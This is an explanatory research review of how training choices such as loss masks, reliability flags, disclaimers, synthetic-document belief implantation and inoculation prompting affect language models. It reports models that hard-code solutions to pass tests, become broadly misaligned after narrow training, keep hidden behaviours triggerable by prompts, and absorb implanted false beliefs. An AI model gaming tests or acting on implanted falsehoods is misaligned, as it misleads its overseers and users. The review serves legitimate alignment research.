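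Yuan and colleagues chose the incorrect replacement words in two ways. Random replacement draws a token uniformly from the vocabulary. Predictable replacement uses a small pretrained language model to rank possible next words from the preceding text, then picks one ranked between 10th and 50th. It skips higher-ranked words because they often include the original or a close variant. The software accepts only complete English words of at least four letters and excludes function words such as "with". Neither method uses the words that follow.

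The two kinds of replacement differ in how hard they are to predict. A GPT-2-large model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original words, 6.6 on predictable replacements and 17.4 on random ones, corresponding to probabilities of about 1 in 55, 1 in 740 and 1 in 36 million.

The main experiment trained GPT-2-large (774 million weights) from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text with about 10% of the tokens replaced. Yuan and colleagues repeated it with SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and with pretrained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They define damage as the increase in next-token loss on clean, unseen text, compared with a matching model trained on clean text.

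### Random words are worse targets, plausible words are worse context

When the wrong words served as both targets and context, random and predictable replacement did similar damage to GPT-2-large, because random words did more damage as targets and predictable words did more as context. With 10% of tokens replaced, the gap in loss was 0.06 to 0.09 for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 for context across the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 models. (An increase of 0.07 in loss raises perplexity by about 7%.) Replacing only 3% of tokens shrank the gaps to 0.03 and 0.01 but didn't reverse them. The pattern also held in all three runs of each of the two repeated settings.

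The context-only version of GPT-2-large did better than the target-only version on 99.6% of 19,531 unseen passages when the replacements were random, but worse on 95.1% when they were predictable. Plausible wrong words therefore harmed the model more when it only read them than when it only had to predict them. This is some of the clearest evidence that text can change a model even when no loss is computed on it.

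A simple calculation suggests why random words are worse targets. In target-only training, the context is clean and doesn't indicate which targets are wrong. If the model learns the corrupted data perfectly, it gives a tenth of its probability to wrong words at every position, so a true word with probability p gets only 0.9p. That raises the loss on clean text by −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Random replacement spreads the missing tenth over about 50,000 tokens, so almost none of it goes back to the true word.

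Predictable replacement concentrates the missing tenth of the probability on far fewer words, about 28 per position in the SmolLM2 experiments. Suppose the true word has a probability of 0.4% and is one of those 28 candidates. Its probability then rises to 0.9 × 0.4% + 10%/28, or about 0.72%. This gain offsets some of the damage at other positions.

When corrupted text is used as context, random words probably do less harm than plausible ones because they are easier to spot. A model can learn to ignore a word that makes no sense after "My Tasks will", but "lead" looks like any other word in the text. If a tenth of ordinary-looking words are wrong, training favors relying less on all of them, which makes the model's predictions worse on clean text. Some of the measured damage, whether the corrupted text is target or context, therefore comes from the model adapting to noisy data and then being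 tested on clean data.

### Fit with the words before and after

Predictable replacement guarantees that a word fits the text before it, but the word may not fit the text after it. Both "lead" and "remain" are reasonable after "My Tasks will", but "remain" doesn't make sense before "you to the tasks".

Yuan and colleagues separately varied how well replacements fit the preceding text and how well they fit the following text. At each of 102 million positions, they chose four replacements, one for each combination of good and poor fit. To measure fit with the following text, they inserted each candidate and computed a small model's average loss on the next 16 tokens. They trained a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion weights on each of the four sets, once with the replacements only as targets and once with them only as context.

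Words that fitted the preceding text did less damage as targets, whether or not they fitted what followed. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fitted what followed, but more if they didn't. A word is therefore especially harmful as context when it fits the preceding text but leads the model to expect the wrong continuation. Each of these eight models comes from a single training run, so the slight reduction in damage is less certain than the larger pattern.

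### Machine-written passages in human text

A language model picks each word to fit the words before it, so a passage it writes normally fits both the preceding text and the text the model writes next. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-2-medium, with its weights fixed, write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text and then let the original text resume, so the words after the insertion were not written to match it. The table gives the same model's average loss on the inserted tokens and the increase in its loss on the first human token after them.

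| Inserted text | Loss on inserted tokens | Increase in loss on the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by greedy decoding | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Generated by unrestricted sampling | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The more predictable the inserted text was, the more it disrupted the model's predictions when the human writing resumed. This is probably because a fluent passage makes the model confident in a continuation that doesn't follow, while gibberish leaves it uncertain, so its predictions are less wrong.

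In training, generated passages did less damage than random tokens in the same places when used as targets, but more when used as context. When used as both, they did less damage overall because the benefit of easier targets outweighed the harm from worse context. For GPT-2-medium, the damage was 0.018 with greedy passages and 0.025 with random tokens. In a separate comparison, it was 0.009 with passages from nucleus sampling and 0.028 with random tokens.

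The experiment resembles the case of a human article with a machine-written paragraph pasted into it. It is less relevant to documents that a model wrote in full, such as the synthetic stories about AI in the first section, because nothing in them interrupts the model's own continuation.

### The same positions used for a mask and for a flag

These results suggest that a loss mask may fail to prevent much of the harm from a plausible wrong word. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving the training software the exact positions of all the predictable replacements and comparing two uses of that information.

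The loss mask removes "lead" as a target in the example sentence but leaves it in the context for the four words after it.

The alternative, a reliability flag, keeps the loss on every word and tells the model which words to distrust. The model learns two lists of numbers, one meaning "reliable" and one meaning "unreliable". The software adds the appropriate list to the token's representation as it enters the network:

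hᵢ = e(zᵢ) + s · r,

where e(zᵢ) is the token's usual representation, r is the list for its label, and s, here 0.5, sets the strength of the flag. A model predicts each word before reading it, so the flag on "lead" can't affect the prediction of "lead" itself. It affects only the predictions that come afterwards. (Korbak and colleagues' good and bad tags, by contrast, came before the text they described, so they also affected how the model predicted that text.) During testing, the software marks every word as reliable.

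The score is the share of the damage a method recovers. For example, suppose the loss is 3.00 after clean training and 3.10 after training on corrupted text. A method that ends with a loss of 3.06 scores 40%, and one that ends with a loss of 3.113 scores −13%.

| Treatment | GPT-2-large | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask on the wrong words | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag on the wrong words | 39% | 41% |
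| Same number of flags at random positions | −1% | – |

On GPT-2-large, the flag lowered the loss on 97% of test passages, while the mask lowered it on only 17%. Flags at random positions did not help, so the improvement comes from the information about which words are wrong, not from the extra weights. About 60% of the damage remained with the flag, and part of that must come from the loss on the wrong words, which the flag does not remove.

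### Why the mask recovered nothing

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the mask's failure. Knowing which positions are corrupted might not help against this kind of corruption, or the mask might address the corrupted words' role as targets when their role as context does more harm. The flag's success rules out the first explanation. The second fits their earlier finding that predictable replacements do more damage as context than as targets, since a mask leaves the wrong word in the context for every later prediction.

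This explains why the mask couldn't undo most of the damage, but not why it undid none of it. Predictable replacements also do some damage as targets, and the mask should have removed that part. One possible reason it didn't is that masking removed about a tenth of all targets, leaving the model fewer predictions to learn from. The context-only runs kept all their targets by using the right word as the target at each corrupted position, which a developer who knows only that a word is wrong cannot do.

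The wrong targets may also have been somewhat useful. A pretrained model generated them, so predicting them could help a new model learn which words are plausible in context. Early in training, that may be better than having no target at all. Masking the loss on a random tenth of the words in clean text would show how much having fewer targets hurts the model, which would help separate these two explanations.

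The paper contains no case where the mask helped, but it doesn't test the mask on random replacements, where it would have the best chance. These do more damage as targets than as context, so removing their loss might well undo some of that damage. Yuan and colleagues also don't report a run with both a mask and a flag. That combination would be the natural choice for text a model should read but not imitate, because a flag alone still trains the model to write "lead".

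### When masked text is misleading

The experiment measured how well fairly small models predict clean web text after training on text corrupted in a way no human writer would produce. The labels marking wrong words were perfect, whereas a real classifier would miss some wrong words and flag some correct ones. How far the result applies to other masked text depends mainly on whether that text misleads the model about what comes next.

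An insult in a forum thread is usually a good guide to the moderator's reply, so the mask's failure here doesn't contradict the toxicity experiment, where Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn from the insult as context. They also used a different measure, which was how well probes could recognise toxic comments.

A wrong date in an otherwise accurate article is closer to predictable replacement. Masking the date keeps the article from training the model to write it, but the loss on later sentences still trains the model to use the date as if it were correct. If the rest of the article depends on the true date, the model learns to connect facts that don't belong together. Yuan and colleagues cite Kosireddy and Lucas's finding that a model's activations still encode the identity of masked tokens, so the wrong date remains available to later predictions.

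In the school maths experiment of Ye and colleagues, masking the loss on wrong steps barely changed accuracy, but each wrong step came just before a token that means "go back". Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a mark in the text making the mask unnecessary. The token follows the error instead of being attached to it, but it gives later predictions the same information. If this is right, a developer with agent transcripts full of uncorrected mistakes might gain more from marking the mistakes than from masking them, at least for the quality of later steps. The mask would still help discourage the agent from repeating them.

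Misspellings are another kind of corrupted text, but they usually leave the intended word recognisable. Kojima (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on text with artificial spelling errors and left the misspelled words out of the loss. The models got better at tasks that contained real typos. A mask suits this case because the model should learn to read misspellings but not to write them. The result doesn't show how much the mask contributed, since the training would probably have made the models more familiar with misspellings even without it.

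Noise in the context can improve a model when training data is scarce. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on only 75 million tokens for up to 100 or more passes. Without noise, its loss on unseen text reached a minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass, then rose as the model memorised the data. Replacing 15% of the input words with random ones, but keeping all the targets correct, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to the 28th pass.

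This is context-only noise with random words, which harmed the models of Yuan and colleagues. The results probably differ because the noise changes on every pass, so a model that sees the same text dozens of times can't memorise it. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing 15% of the words with a visible placeholder, which lowered the best loss only to 3.910. They suggest that random words work better because the model has to work out which ones are wrong. A flag would remove that difficulty, so it might be less useful in this setting.

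### Marks on real text

The flag experiment used artificial errors, but Lee and colleagues tested a readable mark on real text about hazardous biology. They kept the ordinary loss on hazardous sentences and masked it only on the special token in front of them, so the mark served as context but the model wasn't trained to produce it. Their main score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards a model for losing accuracy on hazardous questions and keeping it on ordinary virology questions. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.831 when its further pretraining included the marks and 0.701 when only the later fine-tuning did.

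Marking the right sentences mattered here too. The score was highest when the marks covered about 40% of the sentences, which matched how hazardous the fine-tuning questions were. With fewer sentences marked, the model answered more of the hazardous questions correctly, and with more marked, it lost accuracy on ordinary virology. This supports the idea that a model can use a mark to treat some of its training text differently, though the score reflects refusals and knowledge, while Yuan and colleagues measured prediction loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that masking the loss on the mark itself made a model safer, but the reason is unclear.

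None of these experiments tested whether marking a text stops a model from believing it. Prediction loss on clean text is a poor measure of belief, especially when a document is entirely false. The claims in such a document support one another, so each is consistent with the text that follows it, and a model could believe them all with little effect on its ability to predict ordinary text. The effect of using a plain-language warning instead of a flag depends on whether the model applies the warning to the claims or learns the two as separate pieces of text.

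## Disclaimers that tell the model a document is false

A developer who has to train on a false document could put a warning at the top and leave the loss unchanged. This is easier than masking because nobody has to find the exact words that are false. A person who read the warning would know not to trust the rest. A language model can read it too, but the training loss only rewards predicting the text, not heeding the warning.

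### What the loss does with a warning

Suppose a document begins "The following article is false" and then claims that professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. When the model predicts "450", the loss is −log p(450 | warning, article so far). If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.05, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.95, so training raises the logit. The gradient would be the same without the warning if the probability were the same.

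The model could lower this loss by learning either that bakers use 450°F only in articles marked as false or that they use it in general. Both lessons make the training text equally probable, and they differ only when someone asks about cakes without a warning. The warning therefore helps only if the model happens to learn the first.

A loss mask removes the training signal to predict "450", regardless of how the model interprets a warning. But the developer has to find the claim to mask it, and the loss on later words can still train the model to use the claim.

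Conditional training and the reliability flag also leave the loss in place. But in those experiments the model saw both kinds of label throughout training, so learning the difference between them lowered the loss. If every document about cakes carries the same warning, the model has no such contrast to learn from.

### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from attempts to make models believe false claims. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate thousands of documents that assume a claim is true and train a model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. One use is to study how a model behaves when it is wrong about its situation. The documents need not be deceptive. Anthropic uses the same method in alignment training, with documents about Claude's written principles.

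In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to implant 24 false claims, usually one per model. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short tag before each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss.

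The claims fell into four groups:

- Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.
- Subtle claims are technical errors that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Some claims misreport events from before the model's training data ends, such as a golfer's decision in 2022.
- Others concern events after that date, about which the model has no information to contradict them.

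### What counts as belief

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief in several ways. They asked open questions about the claim and had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. They also set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. A model that believes the cake claim should write 450°F into the software for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

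Other tests challenged the model's belief. In one, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. In a test called Context Comparison, the model read full accounts of the true and false versions and chose the more likely one.

Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents usually survived these challenges, except for some egregious claims. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text stating it. Implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones, across sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

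Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the claims as true, but they did the same when the model was only given the claim in its prompt. A forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, argues that putting a false fact in the system prompt doesn't produce belief in any sense that matters. If so, a test that a prompted model can pass is too weak to show belief. The challenges are more informative because prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure.

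### Warnings in documents and in chats

Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to the training text. The shortest was a one-sentence prefix saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false account and identified which parts were false. They also tried a prefix that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", to see whether a more striking warning would work better.

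The chat versions are generated conversations in which an assistant gives answers that fit the false claim. The warning appears at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply, and the loss covers both sides of the conversation.

| Marker | Training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
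| Warning that lists what is false | Documents | The same |
| "Makebelievistan" warning | Documents | The same |
| One-sentence warning | Chats | The same, with slightly less belief when the user's message carried it |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | No belief in egregious claims, much less on Context Comparison for others |
| Instruction to pretend | Chats | No belief in any group of claims |

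The warnings were least effective when the falsehoods were plausible. A developer would most want them to work in these cases, because the model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against false claims about gravity but very little against an invented detail of a golfer's career.

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Even without warnings, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with warnings, but training still changed its answers.

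Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains synthetic document fine-tuning, then on the false documents. The blog post training did not change how strongly the model believed the false claims.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, models copied insecure code despite warnings against it. As a possible explanation, the paper points to a feature that tracks how code executes, which was about equally active whether the text warned against an exploit or carried one out. If the model represents describing an action and performing it in much the same way, training on one will strengthen the other. Removing the feature during training fixed the problem, but prompting and steering the finished model did not. The analysis concerns code, and it explains copying better than belief, because a model may write an insecure program even if it can correctly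 classify the program as insecure.

### Why pretending worked in chats

The instruction to pretend differed from the other markers. In the chat version, the system prompt contained the false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. The assistant then gave answers that fitted the account. The researchers removed the system prompt before testing, and the model no longer showed the belief.

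Chats implanted beliefs as well as documents did when they had no marker and the loss covered both sides of the conversation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction put the model into a kind of role-play, so training changed how it plays the role but not its ordinary answers.

A simpler explanation may be that the model learned little about cakes because it could already answer from the prompt. In a separate test, an untrained model given a similar instruction to pretend answered open questions as though the claim were true. Such a model already assigns a high probability to the answers in the training chats. If the instruction alone raises the probability of "450" to 0.95, the training gradient on that word's logit is only 0.05. Under a warning that leaves the probability at 0.05, the gradient is 0.95, nineteen times as large.

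The longer document warning also summarised the false account, yet it didn't prevent belief. Including the claim in the context therefore helps only if the model uses it to predict what follows, and an assistant has had far more practice at following a system prompt in a conversation than at using a preamble to predict an article. Measuring the loss on the false answers before training, with and without each marker, would show how much of the difference this explains.

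This result is of limited use to a developer with a collection of real documents. To apply it, the developer would have to know each false claim, write it into a system prompt and turn the documents into conversations, and a developer who knew each false claim could correct the documents instead.

### Tying a belief to a block in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce one model that treats any claim in a marked block of its prompt as something it knows, so that researchers wouldn't have to train a new model for each false belief they study.

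Each training example opens with a system block that states one false claim, followed by a document that assumes the claim is true. The loss is masked on the block and computed as usual on the document. The experiment tests whether the model can learn that a claim holds only in a certain context. A disclaimer also depends on this, although the block isn't one because it doesn't say that the claim is false.

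The main model was Qwen3-8B, trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. The researchers added some documents about true facts so the block wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They also added about 29,000 chat examples. Many were ordinary requests with no block, an empty block or a block about something unrelated, paired with the original model's answers.

A response counted as belief only if it acted on the claim without citing the block as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. For false claims from two public datasets, the rates were lower, rising from about 16% after 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

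Whether the model believed the claim only when the block was present depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates. With the claim in the block, all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the block, belief stayed at the untrained level at the lowest rate, but the model still believed the claim at both higher rates.

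The chat examples also seem to have helped a lot to confine the belief to the block, though they made up less than 6% of the main training mixture. When the researchers trained on documents alone, they reported leakage with no block present of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. Leakage is apparently the share of answers that still followed a false claim.

The block did not prevent other effects, even in the main model. The researchers asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, and the new model gave it 11.6%. Models trained in the ordinary way on a single false claim averaged 34.3%, so the block did reduce this effect.

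### Belief under pressure

To test how firmly the model held a false claim, Sutradhar and Roger put the claim in the block, asked the model whether it was accurate, and then objected twice, the second time saying that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model kept asserting the claim throughout 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the block, raised this to 55%.

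Models trained separately on each claim resisted more strongly and did better on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one about ferry routes in New York City when the claim was that the city is in the Himalayas. A belief that the model read from its context was therefore weaker than one stored by training on the claim itself.

Such a belief is also hard to tell from obedience. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model with the same kind of training, acted on the claim in about 90% of cases, but it did so without citing the block in only 20% of cases or fewer. Most of the time, it was treating the block as an instruction. The reinforcement learning stage makes this harder to judge because it rewarded the model for not citing the block, which is part of the researchers' measure. They acknowledge that this stage may have taught the model to hide its source without changing what it believes.

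They looked for signs of disbelief inside the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate activations into words the model is likely to produce. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false claim in the block and 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one.

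The trained model thus showed almost no sign of marking the claim as false. But across 80 claims, the correlation between this reading and whether the model would defend the claim was close to zero before reinforcement learning. Training also weakened the signal for false statements in a plain system prompt with no block, from 1.74 words to about 0.3. It had therefore partly changed the model's general tendency to register falsehood, even outside the context meant to contain the effect.

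### Storing a claim outright

A warning can fail even when a model can store a claim with a condition as easily as the claim alone, so the claim alone being easier to store can't explain every failure.

In a toy model with only two adjustable numbers, a raises the score of "450" in every context, and b raises it only when there is a warning. If every training document has a warning, both numbers contribute to every prediction and receive the same gradient, so they rise together and each supplies half of the total increase. Without the warning, the half supplied by a remains.

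The table shows this for three claims. In each case, training continues until the model gives the false word a probability of 88% after a warning.

| Claim | Probability before training | After training, with warning | After training, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 27% | 88% | 62% |
| Unlikely | 1.8% | 88% | 27% |
| Egregious | 0.005% | 88% | 1.8% |

The calculation adds equal amounts to a and b in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The egregious claim starts at −10 and has to reach +2, so half the increase brings it only to −4, a probability of 1.8%. The plausible claim starts much closer to the target, so half the increase is enough to make it the more likely answer.

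Slocum and colleagues found this pattern. Warnings weakened models' belief in egregious claims but had little effect on belief in plausible ones. A real network has billions of weights and need not divide what it learns equally among them, so the agreement doesn't establish that this is the cause. It does show that a model can absorb a claim even when it interprets the warning correctly.

Under the two-number model, a possible remedy is to add training examples that give the correct temperature, 350°F, without a warning. These would push a back down and leave b to account for the false documents. Sutradhar and Roger's chats had a similar effect, although they were ordinary requests, not corrections of the false claims.

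*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models store what all their training examples have in common. It compares models' activations on the first five tokens of random web text before and after fine-tuning. Even on this text, the change in activations pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false baking facts, the change translated into words such as "culinary". Removing this change made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though in some cases the model then learned what it was meant to learn less well.

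Slocum and colleagues added the tag and the web pages because their models kept bringing up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. With both in place, the models mentioned the claim less often but believed it about as much. The condition they had learned affected when they talked about the claim, but not whether they treated it as true. Ordinary web pages show a model that most text isn't about cakes, but very few of them give the correct oven temperature, which would contradict the claim.

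Belief fell when the researchers put loss on the tag instead of masking it, especially on Context Comparison and on questions about the claim's consequences. The reason is not obvious, since the tag is only a small part of a 500-token document.

### Unfamiliar kinds of warning

A second explanation is that pretraining gives a model little practice with such warnings. Few web pages begin with a warning that everything below is false and then continue for 500 words in a confident tone. A novel has an author known for fiction, and a disputed claim usually comes with the name of someone who disputes it. Pretraining rewards a model for using these cues because they help it predict the text.

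Some informal fine-tuning tests support this. LessWrong user gabeorosan reported that models mostly ignored a flat statement that the document below was false. Framings of about the same length reduced belief significantly when they named a known fiction author or had a credible expert call the claim false. The post is short and the experiments are ongoing, so it deserves less weight than a full study, but it is the most direct test of the idea because it varied how familiar the warning was.

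The instruction to pretend worked in chats, which also fits, because assistant training gives a model a lot of practice with system prompts. The "Makebelievistan" prefix failed, which fits too, because it was more noticeable than the plain warning but no more like ordinary text.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no strong effect on belief. This result fits less well with the idea that models learn from pretraining to weigh a text by its source, since these changes should then have mattered. However, the rewritten documents all supported the claim, whereas gabeorosan's expert contradicted it. A model may be more sensitive to a named person's denial than to the reputation of those who agree.

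The two explanations are compatible. The model already uses familiar cues to predict what follows, so in the two-number example b would start high and training would add less to a. But the remedies differ: developers should phrase warnings as ordinary writers do if familiarity is the main problem, and add correct text without warnings if lack of contrast is. An experiment that trained models on plain and familiar warnings, each with and without corrections, would show which matters more.

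### Masking the claim and training on the rebuttal

A developer could also combine the methods, by masking the false claim and keeping the loss on a rebuttal. Take this text:

> One website tells readers to bake cakes at 450°F. That is wrong, and the usual setting is 350°F.

With "450°F" masked, the model is no longer trained to write that temperature after "bake cakes at". The gradient from the loss on "wrong" trains the model to represent the claim in a way that helps predict a denial. The loss on "350°F" trains the model to give the right temperature and lowers the probability of "450°F" at that position, whereas a penalty on the false words would not supply the right answer.

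The rebuttal has to come after the claim. If it comes first, as the disclaimers did, the model predicts it before reading the claim, so the loss on the rebuttal can't train the model to recognise the claim.

Finding everything to mask would be harder than the example suggests. Sutradhar and Roger's generator wrote documents that stated a claim, assumed it as background, mentioned it in passing or elaborated on it. Masking only the explicit statements would leave the loss on a paragraph about the fire precautions that bakeries need at such temperatures, which also teaches the claim. In the extreme case of their own set-up, the statement in the block carried no loss but the document after it did, and without the right learning rate and chat examples the model came to believe the claim in general.

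The training data would also need true statements followed by confirmations. If a denial followed every masked statement, the model could predict the denials without learning which statements are false, and might start to reject true ones.

No published study seems to have tested disclaimers combined with loss masking on factual beliefs. The closest is Ye and colleagues' school maths experiment, in which a correction followed each error and masking the errors barely changed accuracy. Masking should matter more for synthetic documents, because they repeat the same false claim thousands of times, whereas the maths errors varied.

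A fair test of masking would include a comparison version with the false claim deleted and only the correction left. Text that says cakes bake at 350°F may be enough to keep the model's belief accurate, even if the model never reads the false temperature. Masking would then have to do better than deletion at something else, such as helping the model recognise the false claim when a user repeats it.

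## Masked instructions and markers that change what the rest of the text teaches

Warnings did little to stop models from believing false claims, but an instruction to pretend worked in chats. Inoculation prompting uses a similar instruction against bad behaviour. Researchers put a request for the behaviour in front of each bad training example and leave the request out when people use the model. The model then shows the behaviour much less than if it had trained on the examples alone. The bad text keeps its loss and the mask covers only the request, so the difference comes from text that the model reads but doesn't learn to write.

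### Asking for the behaviour in advance

Two groups described the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with half of the solutions in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards, the model answered ordinary requests in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on the Spanish examples and no system prompt on the French ones. Without that prompt, the new model never answered in Spanish when tested.

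In another test, every solution was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the same instruction in front, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. This may be because the instruction reduces the loss from Spanish but not from capitals. Suppose that before training the model gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 1% each, independently. Each choice then adds 4.61 to the loss on a solution. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 99%, Spanish adds only 0.01 while capitals still add 4.61, so nearly all of the remaining training signal is about capitals.

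Tan and colleagues give the same explanation in words. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. They tested this by giving an instruction a new meaning. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish solutions in capitals. "You are Bob" now held back Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, which it had not done before the first stage. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the reason is unclear.

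Safety researchers care more about emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. A model trained on code with hidden security flaws may start to express hostility to humans when asked about something else. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice in general and not the flaws in the code. Prompts that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect on the insecure-code models.

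### Whether the instruction carried loss

Tan and colleagues write that they "finetune as usual" after adding the instruction. For chat models this normally means completion-only training, with no loss on the system prompt, but their description of the method doesn't mention a mask. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, likewise describe changing only the training prompts. Two later studies, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, explicitly compute the fine-tuning loss only on the assistant's replies. Inoculation prompting works in both, so the model doesn't have to learn to write the instruction for the instruction to have its effect.

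Wichers and colleagues tested four settings. In one, the training data are programming problems with hard-coded solutions, which pass the given test cases but fail on other inputs. The added instruction is to write such solutions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reran this task on Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows how often the model hard-coded its solutions to new problems.

| Training | Nothing in the prompt asks for hard-coding | The prompt asks for hard-coding |
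|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning without an instruction | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| With an English instruction and some clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| With a new token in place of the instruction, and clean examples | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The instruction alone probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 96.3% to 4.9%, because this version of the method also mixes in clean examples, which pair prompts without the instruction with properly written solutions. On a related task, advice about extreme sports, less bad behaviour leaked when clean examples were included than with inoculation prompting alone. Clean examples show the model how to behave when the instruction is absent, as correct oven temperatures without a warning might have done for the false baking documents.

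Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training, because such prompts tend to work better as inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting (IP)*, a third-party summary of their paper, gives correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across the settings. One would expect this if the instruction works by making the bad replies less surprising.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

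### The behaviour stays behind the prompt

The main weakness, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that training with the English instruction more than doubled the rate at which the model hard-coded when asked to. The model had learned the behaviour and associated it with the instruction, much as Korbak and colleagues' models associated toxic text with the bad tag.

Prompts other than the training instruction can also trigger the misaligned behavior. Tan and colleagues found that short system prompts about code security could still make their inoculated models broadly misaligned, even though the prompts asked for nothing malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code behind the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts. A prompt similar in form to the training instruction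 could trigger such answers even when it meant the opposite. A developer who tests such a model only with its default prompt would miss the problem.

Some of the benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt says. In a forum post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) report that any fixed prompt used throughout training can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. This suppresses wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Rewording the instruction from example to example reduces the effect, since no single string then appears throughout the training data. The effect can't explain all of the benefit, because irrelevant prompts failed to protect the models that Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code.

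The new token in the table's last row is meant to keep users from triggering the behaviour. The researchers teach the model what the token means before fine-tuning, use it as the whole system prompt for the bad examples, and delete it before release so nobody can type it. In the sports task, typing the English instruction made 32% of the Qwen model's answers misaligned after ordinary inoculation with clean examples, but only 0.1% after training with the token. The method failed for two other traits, agreeing with users' wrong answers and writing abusive replies. The training makes the behaviour harder to trigger but doesn't remove it, and an attacker with the weights could search for a prompt that restored the reckless sports advice. This search worked nearly as well on a Gemma model as it did after inoculation in English, about half as well on an OLMo model, and not at all on Qwen.

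### A marker that gets its meaning from documents

A new token can't make bad behaviour less surprising, because the model associates nothing with it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the associations in midtraining, with documents about a special training mode in which researchers let an AI misbehave in order to study it. A new token, the marker, names the mode. In one example, a user mentions jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that outside the mode the AI would have told the user to get emergency care.

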